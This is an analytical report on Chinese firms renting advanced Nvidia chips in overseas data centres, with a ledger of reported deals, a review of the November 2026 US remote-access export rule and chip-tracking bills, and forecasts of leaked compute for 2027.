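Renting is better documented than smuggling. It was mostly legal until November 2026, so the companies signed ordinary contracts and borrowed money to fulfil them, and one had to file its loan papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. But providers rarely name their customers, and press reports often leave out which chips a deal covers or whether they have been installed. The practical first step is to list the known deals, convert each one to H100e, and note how far it has progressed.

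### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A rental can involve three companies. One owns the building and supplies power and cooling, and another owns the chips and runs them as a cloud service. The third is the customer, which sends its work to the chips over the network. Some cloud companies also own the building.

The best-documented example is Nscale, a British cloud company. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale filed an agreement for a $105 million loan from a group of lenders to finance 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips at its data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement names a cloud contract with Spring, a Singapore company that the *Financial Times* reported is a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance could not buy those chips in China, but it could use them in Norway through Nscale, which owned them.

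A lease on a building is much weaker evidence. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bridge Data Centres opened a facility in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022. A Chinese company can lease space and electricity in such a building without a US licence, but since November 2023 its subsidiaries have needed one to receive controlled chips. If the building contains recent Nvidia chips, another company probably owns them.

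Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. Long contracts help the provider borrow and guarantee the customer a supply of chips that are hard to get. Some customers also pay early. Dina (2026) reports in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, is paying about 30% upfront on a $7 billion lease from the American cloud company Oracle.

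### Why Chinese firms train abroad and serve users at home

People who work in data centres told the Chinese magazine *Caijing* that many Chinese AI companies have compromised by training models abroad and running them for users in China. Wallstreetcn's reprint of the *Caijing* article, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, attributes this to China having plenty of low-end and mid-range computing power but too little of the high-end kind that very large training runs require.

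The compromise makes technical sense. A large training run uses thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so slow chips or slow links delay the whole run. User requests are independent, so a company can spread them over many small groups of weaker chips. China also seems to have room for more chips. Its industry ministry reported that the country's computing facilities had filled only 71.4% of their rack space on average by the end of June 2026.

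Not every company splits its work this way. Tencent's executives said the company would use new compute first to train larger versions of its Hunyuan models, then to run them, and that its cloud business might later rent it out. Other developers need help running their models for customers. *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (AI钦天监, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the hunt for compute, reports that the developer Zhipu used up nearly all its spare computing power within about a week of releasing GLM-5 and had to suspend sales of its coding subscription. Zhipu has since agreed to share revenue with several foreign cloud companies that will run its models for customers. Moonshot AI has a similar arrangement with Amazon for its model Kimi K3.

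These revenue-sharing deals shouldn't be counted as rented chips, because the cloud company decides what its chips do and the Chinese developer can't train a new model on them. The deals still help the developer, because it can use more of its own chips for research when someone else serves its users.

### A ledger of reported deals

The ledger below counts a B200 as 2.3 H100e, the ratio for chips in an ordinary eight-chip server. Nvidia's 72-chip racks run the same generation slightly faster, at about 2.5 H100e per chip, so the ledger uses 2.5 for the GB300, which Nvidia sells in those racks. (The GB300's main advantages over earlier Blackwells are more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, neither of which affects an 8-bit measure.)

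| Customer and provider | Location | Chips | H100e | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, unnamed provider | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwells | 5,300 | In use by November 2025 |
| ByteDance, Nscale | Norway | 2,304 B200s | 5,300 | In use in 2025 |
| Tencent, Datasection | Japan | up to 15,000 B200s | up to 35,000 | Under contract since December 2025 |
| ByteDance, Aolani | Malaysia | about 36,000 B200s | 83,000 | Planned as of March 2026 |
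| Tencent, Oracle | Southeast Asia | about 100,000, model unknown | 100,000–250,000 | Signed in 2026, perhaps installed |
| Tencent, Nscale | Indonesia | about 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | Planned as of December 2026 |
| Total | | about 162,000 | 240,000–390,000 | |

Nearly all of these figures come from two newspapers. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported on INF Tech in November 2025 and on ByteDance's plans with Aolani in March 2026. The *Financial Times* reported both of Tencent's 2026 deals and identified ByteDance as the company behind Spring. Most other coverage repeats these reports, so additional articles about the Oracle lease don't add independent evidence.

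The Datasection entry is an upper limit because Tencent reportedly gets most, not all, of the company's first batch of chips. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s. Benzinga more cautiously reports that Datasection has contracts worth over $1.2 billion, largely with one customer, covering "a significant portion" of its first 15,000 Blackwells.

The ByteDance and Aolani figure is for planned hardware. AI钦天监, citing Reuters' account of the *Journal* story, puts the hardware at more than $2.5 billion and says it is for overseas research and development and for meeting demand from customers around the world. Some of the chips would presumably serve TikTok and ByteDance's other foreign products. All of them would still count as leakage, because a restricted company would be using them, but not all would be available for training.

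Tencent's deal with Nscale may involve twice as much compute as the ledger counts. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that holds two processors, so the reported 6,000 GB300 chips could mean 12,000 processors, or 30,000 H100e. The ledger counts them as 6,000 processors because reporters usually count processors rather than modules.

### Which chips Tencent is renting from Oracle

The Oracle lease accounts for between two-fifths and two-thirds of the total compute counted here, but nobody has published which chips it covers. The *Financial Times* described them as advanced chips that are not available in China. As of 1 October, neither company had confirmed the deal (Holloway 2026, *Tencent's $7bn Oracle chip lease*). If the chips are H100s or H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed, the lease provides 100,000 H100e. If they are Blackwells, it provides 230,000 to 250,000.

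The price gives a clue. Seven billion dollars for 100,000 chips is $70,000 per chip, and over five years that comes to about $1.60 an hour:

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour

Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, estimated that the deal's rental price is 43% below the standard rate for an H100. Customers get discounts for reserving many chips for years and paying part of the bill early, but a B200 should cost considerably more than an H100.

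Aolani's planned hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion for 36,000 B200s, or about $70,000 per chip. If Oracle were renting out B200s at the reported price, five years of rent would barely cover hardware that expensive, even before electricity. The hardware figure may include more than servers, and Oracle may have accepted a thin margin or bought its chips more cheaply. Still, the prices fit older chips better than Blackwells, which makes the lower end of the ledger, around 240,000 H100e, more likely than the upper end.

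### Announced, installed and in use

Only two of the six deals have good evidence that the customer has used the chips, and they are the two smallest. The *Journal* reported that INF Tech was already training models on its Indonesian chips. Dina cites a Tom's Hardware calculation that ByteDance paid Nscale about $24 million in 2025. Together, the two deals account for about 10,600 H100e, or 3% to 4% of the ledger.

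Nscale's revenue also allows a rough check on the number of chips in use. If ByteDance paid $2 to $3 an hour for each B200, $24 million would pay for 2,304 chips for 145 to 217 days. Nscale first signed the loan for the chips on 12 June 2025, which left 202 days in the year, so the revenue is consistent with the cluster running for most or all of that time.

The same method suggests that ByteDance now rents more from Nscale than the Norwegian contract covers. Nscale's largest customer provided 52% of its $140.6 million revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million. At the same prices, that pays for 5,600 to 8,400 chips running for the full six months. Nscale did not name this customer in its prospectus, but if it was still ByteDance, the company was using roughly two to four times as many chips as the loan agreement covers. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting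 Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nscale also serves ByteDance from Iceland, and that business may explain part of the difference.

It is less clear whether Tencent can already use the chips from its two larger deals. Dina writes that the Oracle chips "sit in several Oracle data centres", which suggests that at least some are installed, but describes Tencent's use of them in the future tense. Datasection had contracts for its first Blackwells by December 2025, and a year later they are probably running. If the chips from both deals are counted as installed, Tencent, ByteDance and INF Tech can now use between 145,000 and 295,000 H100e in total.

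The remaining 98,000 H100e, from Aolani and from Nscale's Indonesian site, may never arrive. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Nscale's Chinese deals are at different stages and that Tencent "plans to lease" the Indonesian capacity. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) reports that Nscale had only 50,000 of its planned 461,000 AI chips active in November 2026. After the United States issued its new rule in November, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

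### How much the ledger misses

The ledger contains only deals that reporters have described in some detail, and Nscale again shows how much that can leave out. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relays the *Financial Times*' finding that the customers in these deals include ByteDance and Tencent. Renting a chip for five years costs $70,000 at the Oracle price and about $130,000 at $3 an hour, so $3 billion would pay for roughly 23,000 to 43,000 chips. The two Nscale deals in the ledger cover only 8,300. If those prices and contract lengths are about right, the ledger includes between a fifth and a third of the chips Nscale has agreed to rent to Chinese customers.

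In December 2026 the *New York Times* published a count of data centres instead of chips. According to Faisal, it found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The reporters used investment filings, trade records and industry data. They also found that American banks, hedge funds and pension administrators had invested nearly $7.5 billion in companies with ties to China that build, supply or run data centres in the region.

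The count shows that Chinese demand is a large part of the region's business. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese firms dominate the rental market there. But 29 out of 85 does not mean that Chinese companies use a third of the region's AI chips. The count includes a data centre whether its Chinese customers fill the whole building or a few racks, and some of these sites may hold no advanced chips. The true number of sites could also be higher, because the *Times* could only count the links it found.

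The industry analysts Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, measure the market by electrical power. They expect the data-centre capacity that China's largest cloud companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. One can turn power into computing speed as follows:

H100e = leased power × share that runs AI chips ÷ power per chip × H100e per chip

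A Blackwell chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. If Blackwells used all 2 gigawatts, there would be a million of them, equal to 2.3 million H100e. That is an upper limit, since the leased buildings also hold ordinary servers, older chips and empty racks. If Blackwells used a quarter of the power, the total would be about 580,000 H100e. Everlyn and colleagues don't give Blackwells' share of the power in their public summary, so any lower estimate is less certain than the upper limit.

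Their estimate also leaves out chips rented from Western clouds. Everlyn and colleagues say Chinese cloud companies rent "hundreds of thousands" of these, on top of the capacity they lease in buildings. The ledger lists about 108,000, nearly all of them Oracle's. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, reporters have described little more than half of these chips in any detail, and possibly far fewer.

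The only published total in H100e is the 670,000 that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cites from press reports. The known pieces add up to between 360,000 and 610,000 H100e, which is fairly close. The ledger contributes 240,000 to 390,000, and Nscale's undescribed contracts might contribute another 34,000 to 80,000. The 86,000 processors that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites add about 86,000 if they are all H100s, or about 140,000 if half are Blackwells. The sum includes chips not yet installed but leaves out every deal that has stayed private.

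### Comparing rented and smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate for compute smuggled through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, almost the same as the 670,000 estimated for renting. The closeness of the two numbers is a coincidence and is no reason to trust either. The smuggling estimate has a wide margin of error, and nobody has published a margin of error for the renting estimate.

The ledger is best compared with Epoch AI's database of known smuggling cases, because both contain only what investigators and reporters have found. The smuggling cases total 282,000 H100e if every allegation is true, and the ledger totals 240,000 to 390,000 H100e if every plan goes ahead. The 660,000 figure includes an allowance for undetected smuggling, so the ledger's lower total does not show that renting is the smaller leak.

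The rental and smuggling totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. The smuggling estimate stops at the end of 2025, when only about 46,000 H100e of the ledger were under contract. The other deals became public in 2026. Chinese companies were certainly renting more than 46,000 H100e before 2026, since Megaspeed alone probably had more to offer, so the ledger grew partly because press interest did. If smugglers kept up their 2025 pace through 2026, the smuggled total would have reached about 1.1 million H100e, making the rented total smaller by comparison.

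Renting can also give a single company access to many more chips than smuggling usually does. Buyers of smuggled chips often order only a few hundred at a time, while Tencent's lease from Oracle covers 100,000. Oracle has spread these over several data centres, but each site may still hold more chips than most buyers of smuggled hardware could assemble. The renter also gets working machines with the manufacturer's support. However, a provider can cut off a renter, whereas a smuggled chip in Shanghai will keep working whatever BIS decides. Nscale, for example, now needs a US licence to keep serving ByteDance.

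### How to avoid counting too much

The largest errors come from treating a data centre's whole capacity as AI training. The Malaysian site that Bridge Data Centres developed for ByteDance has a planned capacity of 110 megawatts, enough to run about 55,000 Blackwells, or 127,000 H100e. But its first phase opened in October 2022, about two years before Nvidia began shipping Blackwells in volume. AI钦天监 makes the same point about Alibaba, which has five data centres in Malaysia. It says that one cannot convert cloud sites directly into a number of Nvidia chips, or assume that all of them train Alibaba's Qwen models.

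Regional totals are even less suitable. Contracted capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to figures from the research firm Structure Research cited by Wallstreetcn. That total includes contracts with American and other customers, and some of the contracts are for buildings that do not exist yet. Nvidia's sales figures are no easier to use, because they are broken down by billing address, which shows who paid for the chips but not who rents them. Customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for nearly a quarter of Nvidia's revenue by the summer of 2025, but more than 99% of the equipment they paid for went elsewhere.

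The same chip can also be counted as both rented and smuggled. Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate assumes that half of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors went to China, so counting all of Megaspeed's imports as rentals would count those 25,000 chips twice. Chips that an inspector has seen in a foreign data centre should be counted as rented, and the missing ones as smuggled, weighted by how likely the evidence makes it that they were.

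Subletting can also cause double counting within the rental figures. If Tencent's cloud business rents some of its Oracle chips to a smaller Chinese developer, and the developer announces its own access, anyone who records both companies' access will count those chips twice. Adding Nscale's $3 billion total to the two Nscale deals in the ledger would also double count, because the total already covers at least one of them. So would adding the *Times*' data centres to Everlyn and colleagues' gigawatt figures, since both include many of the same buildings.

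The length of a contract can distort an estimate. Over five years, the Oracle lease gives Tencent up to 500,000 chip-years of computing, but Tencent can never use more than 100,000 chips at once. Dividing the 100,000 by five would also be wrong, because a customer can use every chip it has reserved in each year of the contract. A training run depends on how many chips are working when it starts, and a contract gives that number only if the provider has installed all of them. Some providers will not have done so for years. For example, a large Brazilian data centre that a developer is building for ByteDance should begin operating in the third quarter of 2027.

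### Renting inside the United States

All six deals in the ledger involve chips outside the United States, but Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside it until late 2026. Tan thinks they probably did, but notes that much less is known about this than about renting in other countries. No press report or court case about the known deals gives a number of chips.

Some of the known chips may be in the United States. Everlyn and colleagues do not state in their public summary where the "hundreds of thousands" of chips from Western clouds are. Amazon sells access to Kimi K3 through its cloud, quite possibly from American data centres, but under one of the revenue-sharing arrangements in which the developer doesn't control the chips.

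Tan suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries because the American government has more legal and practical ability to gather intelligence within its own borders. That is a plausible reason for them to rent little in the United States, but probably not a decisive one. Tan also explains that American surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, yet Tencent still signed with Oracle, an American provider. Some Chinese companies willing to accept that exposure may also have rented in American data centres, particularly for ordinary commercial work.

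An estimate should therefore list rental inside the United States as unknown instead of zero. The amount could be large because most of the world's AI chips are there. The largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. If about 72% of those are in the United States, 1% of the American stock is more than 140,000 chips, nearly as many as in all six foreign deals combined. The cloud companies could settle the question with their billing records, but they have not published them.

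## How much leakage the new controls are likely to leave

The smuggling and rental estimates describe leakage under the old rules. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has also required licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for advanced chips going to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. BIS issued the rule before taking comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change. The remaining leakage in 2027 will depend mainly on how many licences BIS grants and on where Chinese customers go if they lose their rented chips.

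### What the rule requires

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the shipper knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. BIS will review applications case by case.

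A significant volume means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the summed processing performance of the chips the data centre provides to these companies. The limit applies to a single site or to a group of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

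BIS controls the shipment of a chip and makes the licence depend on who will use it. Robinson (2026) points out in *Commerce makes overseas data centers answer for who rents their advanced chips* that BIS did not declare renting out a chip to be an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that this approach narrows BIS's 2009 position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

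A data centre can also need a licence for chips it already has. US export regulations treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, which BIS can control. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Tencent, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

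Much depends on what a shipper knows. According to Robinson, knowledge under the regulations includes awareness of a high probability, which is inferred when someone deliberately ignores the facts. BIS expects shippers to collect each data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes the shipper knew about any Chinese use unless the shipper can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers a customer from outside China who uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

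BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main foreign product, TikTok, depends on a recommender system.

The other main requirement is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so Oracle can keep sending chips to its own data centres in Southeast Asia. The exemption does not cover the data-centre requirement, so Oracle still needs a licence to provide a large number of those chips to Tencent.

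According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), BIS may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

### What fits under the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold corresponds to about 758 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The same limit allows about 330 of the newer B200s. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations:

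758 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This much computing power is enough to train a capable model by the standards of a few years ago. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, one of the best open-weight models of late 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 758 chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years on those chips, or about five years in 8-bit arithmetic.

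The threshold is strict by earlier US standards. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary of the abandoned Diffusion Rule, explains that the rule would have let an ordinary foreign buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a licence exception for low-risk amounts. That is about 1,700 H100s a year, and Chinese companies could not have used the exception. Even the two smallest known rentals, INF Tech's in Indonesia and ByteDance's in Norway, are each about seven times the threshold.

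A company could still rent smaller amounts at several unlinked sites. Ten such rentals would provide about 7,600 H100s, which would be useful for running models or for many separate experiments. They would be much less useful for a single large training run, because connecting the sites for it would make them linked data centres. The threshold therefore restricts frontier training much more than smaller uses.

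### Whether BIS can enforce it

BIS is a small agency, with a budget of about $191 million in the 2024 fiscal year and fewer than 600 staff to license and police exports of every controlled product, not just chips. The Supermicro defendants allegedly bought servers worth 13 times that budget. The new rule adds to the work of the agency, which must now process licences for five more countries and for every large data centre that wants to keep its Chinese customers. Many of those data centres will presumably apply before the same February deadline.

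BIS has dealt with this partly by shifting the work to Nvidia, the server makers and the data centres, which must investigate their customers or risk penalties. Compliance departments have blocked some smugglers' orders, but one of Supermicro's founders allegedly got around the company's compliance hold on Megaspeed.

The threat of losing future chips should work well on fast-growing companies. Nscale, for example, has yet to install nearly nine-tenths of the chips it plans to run, and it would be foolish to risk those for one customer, even a large one. A provider that has already bought all the chips it wants has much less to lose, at least if BIS enforces the February deadline only by restricting future exports.

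Some uses will be hard to check even when companies are honest. A data centre can usually find out who pays for its chips, but it may not be able to tell who owns that customer or whether that customer's own customers are Chinese. The recommender exemption is also hard to check, because chips that run a recommender can also train a language model. Providers would have to look at what the chips are doing to know whether the exemption still applies, and they often promise their customers not to.

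The rule also appears to leave out data centres in the United States. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, which don't include Nvidia delivering a chip to Virginia. American providers would still have to obey the older restrictions on helping with weapons and military intelligence, but ordinary commercial renting inside the country may remain legal. The size of this gap is the hardest to judge because nobody has measured how much of this renting happens.

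Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence of diversion and no way to tell whether enforcement is succeeding. The court cases and Megaspeed's imports make the choice of Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia easy to understand, but there is less public evidence for including Brazil. The lack of a measure of success is the more serious complaint, because a fall in detected cases could mean either that smuggling had fallen or that smugglers had become harder to catch.

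### What Congress could add

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access directly, whether or not anyone ships a chip. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule ten months later. Now that the rule exists, the bill would add less, mainly a firmer legal basis. A data centre that already owns its chips might argue in court that taking on a new customer is not a transfer, and an explicit power over remote access would settle that question. The bill could also let BIS regulate Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States.

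A separate bill against smuggling, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a way to verify their location. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are facility inspections, company attestations and chips that report their location by answering a signal, or "ping".

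Pings use a chip's response time to limit how far away it can be. A server at a known place sends a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip look further away than it is, but it can't look closer unless someone has copied the secret key it uses to answer. A few servers in the right places can show that a chip is still in Malaysia and not in Shanghai.

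The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement them. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but the industry has at least as strong an interest in avoiding new obligations, and the physics behind the tracking is not in dispute.

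The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, and the options differ greatly in strength. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that "periodic" audits would give a dishonest company time to prepare. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case support this objection, and they could not have answered a ping.

Even the best mechanism would do little in 2027. The version Rehman quotes, which a House committee passed in March 2026, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and applies only to chips exported after that, so it would not locate chips that smugglers have already delivered. It also would not help against renting, because a ping shows where a chip is but not who is using it.

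The Chip Security Act's location checks may nonetheless become law soon. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the other two, because it was among three chip bills that senators were considering for the defence bill in November.

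### The dispute over ending rentals

Supporters of the rule think the United States should treat renting chips like buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to bring the controls on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. A chip in Malaysia can do the same arithmetic for Tencent as a chip in Shenzhen, so if the United States has a good reason to deny Tencent the chip, it seems to have the same reason to deny Tencent the use of it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, makes the point more bluntly in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), calling the chips "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

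One important difference between renting and buying is that someone outside China controls a rented chip. Tan thinks the intelligence and leverage this control provides may have made BIS reluctant to restrict renting. A government loses that leverage once it carries out its threat to cut off renters.

The argument about leverage is weaker than it was, because BIS chose to license rentals case by case instead of banning them. It can still allow a rental on conditions and withdraw permission later, and it now has more control over each large rental than before. The argument about intelligence holds up better. Any customer who moves from a Malaysian data centre to smuggled chips in China becomes much harder to watch, which could be worse than leaving the rental in place for someone worried about a secret AI project.

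China may also retaliate. On 17 November its commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" if the United States persisted (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The ministry also asked for talks, and a trade truce between the two countries is due to end in January. The United States has given way before. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of companies already on it, as part of a deal in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. It could suspend the rental rule too.

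Critics also fear that the rule will push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reports that Alibaba expects the rule could affect its data-centre plans abroad. Alibaba already designs its own chip, the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful AI chip in China. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in the quarter to September, before the rule existed.

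The main constraint on China's chip industry, however, is that it cannot buy the best manufacturing equipment. Demand is probably not the limit, because Chinese developers already want more chips than they can get. Losing rentals may strengthen the case for investing in Chinese factories over five or ten years, but it can't increase chip production much in 2027.

### Whether renters will turn to smugglers

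If every customer who lost access to a rented chip bought a smuggled one instead, the rule would leave total leakage unchanged and make it harder to see. The best evidence on how much demand shifts comes from the ban on H20 sales between April and July 2025.

Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that the ban had already stopped $2.5 billion of H20 sales and would stop about $8 billion more in the following quarter. The *Financial Times* found more than $1 billion in smuggled sales during the ban, about a tenth of those combined losses.

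The share is larger when measured in computing power, because smugglers were selling much faster chips. The $10.5 billion would have bought about 800,000 H20s at roughly $13,000 each. Each H20 has about 0.15 H100e of computing power, so the ban blocked about 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI converted the smuggled sales to about 44,000 H100e, more than a third of that amount.

Both figures are rough measures of how much demand moved to smugglers. Smugglers were selling chips before April 2025, so some of these sales would have happened without the ban, and the true effect could be well below a third. But the newspaper can't have found every sale. Chinese companies had also bought many H20s before the ban, so they could wait a few months. A longer ban might have sent more of them to smugglers.

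Large renters would find it especially difficult to switch to smuggled chips. Tencent's lease from Oracle alone provides between a fifth and a half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025, and no known smuggling network could quickly replace that much. Tencent and ByteDance also have more to lose from smuggling than a start-up does, because the United States could punish their large businesses abroad. Smaller renters such as INF Tech could more plausibly buy what they need on the black market.

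The new licences for Southeast Asia should also make smuggling harder. Smuggling and remote access often begin with the same shipment, as is suspected in Megaspeed's case. A company that imports chips for a real rental business has a good explanation for ordering thousands of servers, and can divert some of them. If fewer chips go to such companies, smugglers have fewer to take. But data centre operators that lose their Chinese customers will have idle chips, and some may be tempted to sell them.

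Instead of smuggling chips, Chinese companies can also use domestic ones, let foreign cloud companies run their finished models, or buy licensed H200s, although the notice in the Federal Register (2026) requires H200 buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. Some will probably also rent more inside the United States if that is still legal. For all these reasons, smuggling seems likely to replace only a small part of any lost rentals in the first year, perhaps a tenth of the computing power and probably no more than a third.

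### Three cases for 2027

Nobody has published a forecast of leakage under the new rule, so the three cases below are rough calculations from the earlier estimates. They give the compute available to Chinese users at the end of 2027, in H100e. All three start from Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 and assume that Chinese companies were renting 600,000 H100e when the rule took effect. The rental figure is near the top of the range implied by known deals and slightly below the 670,000 that IAPS cites. Rentals licensed by BIS still count as leakage if BIS would not let the same customer buy the chips.

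| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 660,000 | 660,000 |
| Smuggled in 2026 | 240,000 | 480,000 | 960,000 |
| Smuggled in 2027, apart from lost rentals | 120,000 | 480,000 | 960,000 |
| Smuggled in 2027 to replace lost rentals | 0 | 36,000 | 0 |
| Still rented at the end of 2027 | 60,000 | 240,000 | 750,000 |
| Total | 1.1 million | 1.9 million | 3.3 million |

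In the low case, BIS refuses nearly all licences and data centres comply, so only a tenth of the rentals survive. As prosecutions and the new licences take effect, smuggling falls to half its 2025 rate in 2026 and to a quarter of that 2025 rate in 2027. No renters turn to smugglers.

The middle case assumes that 40% of the rentals continue through some mix of licences, the recommender exemption and evasion. It also assumes that smuggling replaces a tenth of the rest and otherwise stays at its 2025 rate.

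In the high case, the United States suspends the rule or grants licences freely, perhaps in return for a trade deal. Rentals grow by about a quarter, in line with what Everlyn and colleagues forecast for the data centres that Chinese companies lease abroad. Smuggling runs at twice its 2025 rate in both years.

The middle case is the most likely of the three, though not by much. Nvidia's decision to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia suggests suppliers are taking the rule seriously, which makes the high figure for rentals less plausible. But US chip policy has changed direction several times since 2022 and could do so again within a year.

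The share of renters who turn to smugglers has little effect on the total. If smugglers replaced a third of the lost rentals instead of a tenth, the middle case would rise from 1.9 million H100e to about 2.0 million. Uncertainty about past smuggling matters much more. The middle assumptions give about 0.9 million H100e at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the stock and the 2025 flow, and about 4.4 million at the top. That range is wider than the one between the low and high cases, so better measurement of smuggling would narrow the forecast more than knowing what BIS will decide. None of the cases includes chips rented inside the United States or subtracts chips that have worn out.

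If rentals had instead grown to 750,000 H100e and smuggling had stayed at its 2025 rate, the total at the end of 2027 would have been about 2.4 million H100e. In the middle case, the rule therefore removes about a fifth of the leakage. It can't remove much more than that in a year, because most of the leaked chips are already in China, where a US licence requirement can't switch them off. The rented share of leaked compute would fall from about a third at the end of 2026 to about an eighth a year later, and the rest would come from chips that nobody outside China can monitor.

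## Whether leaked compute can train a frontier model

To apply the absolute test, one has to know how much compute a frontier training run takes. Leading developers usually keep that secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed part of it. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some at the frontier. At 40% utilisation, about 32,500 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. The smuggled stock is many times larger on any of Epoch AI's estimates:

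| Estimate of compute smuggled through 2025 | H100e | Runs of 10^26 FLOP it could do at once |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 9 |
| Median | 660,000 | 20 |
| High | 1.6 million | 49 |

Rented chips also provide enough compute for such a run. Tencent's lease from Oracle would cover three if the chips are H100s or H200s, and seven or eight if they are Blackwells. But these totals count every chip as available, working and connected to all the others, which is far from true of smuggled chips in particular.

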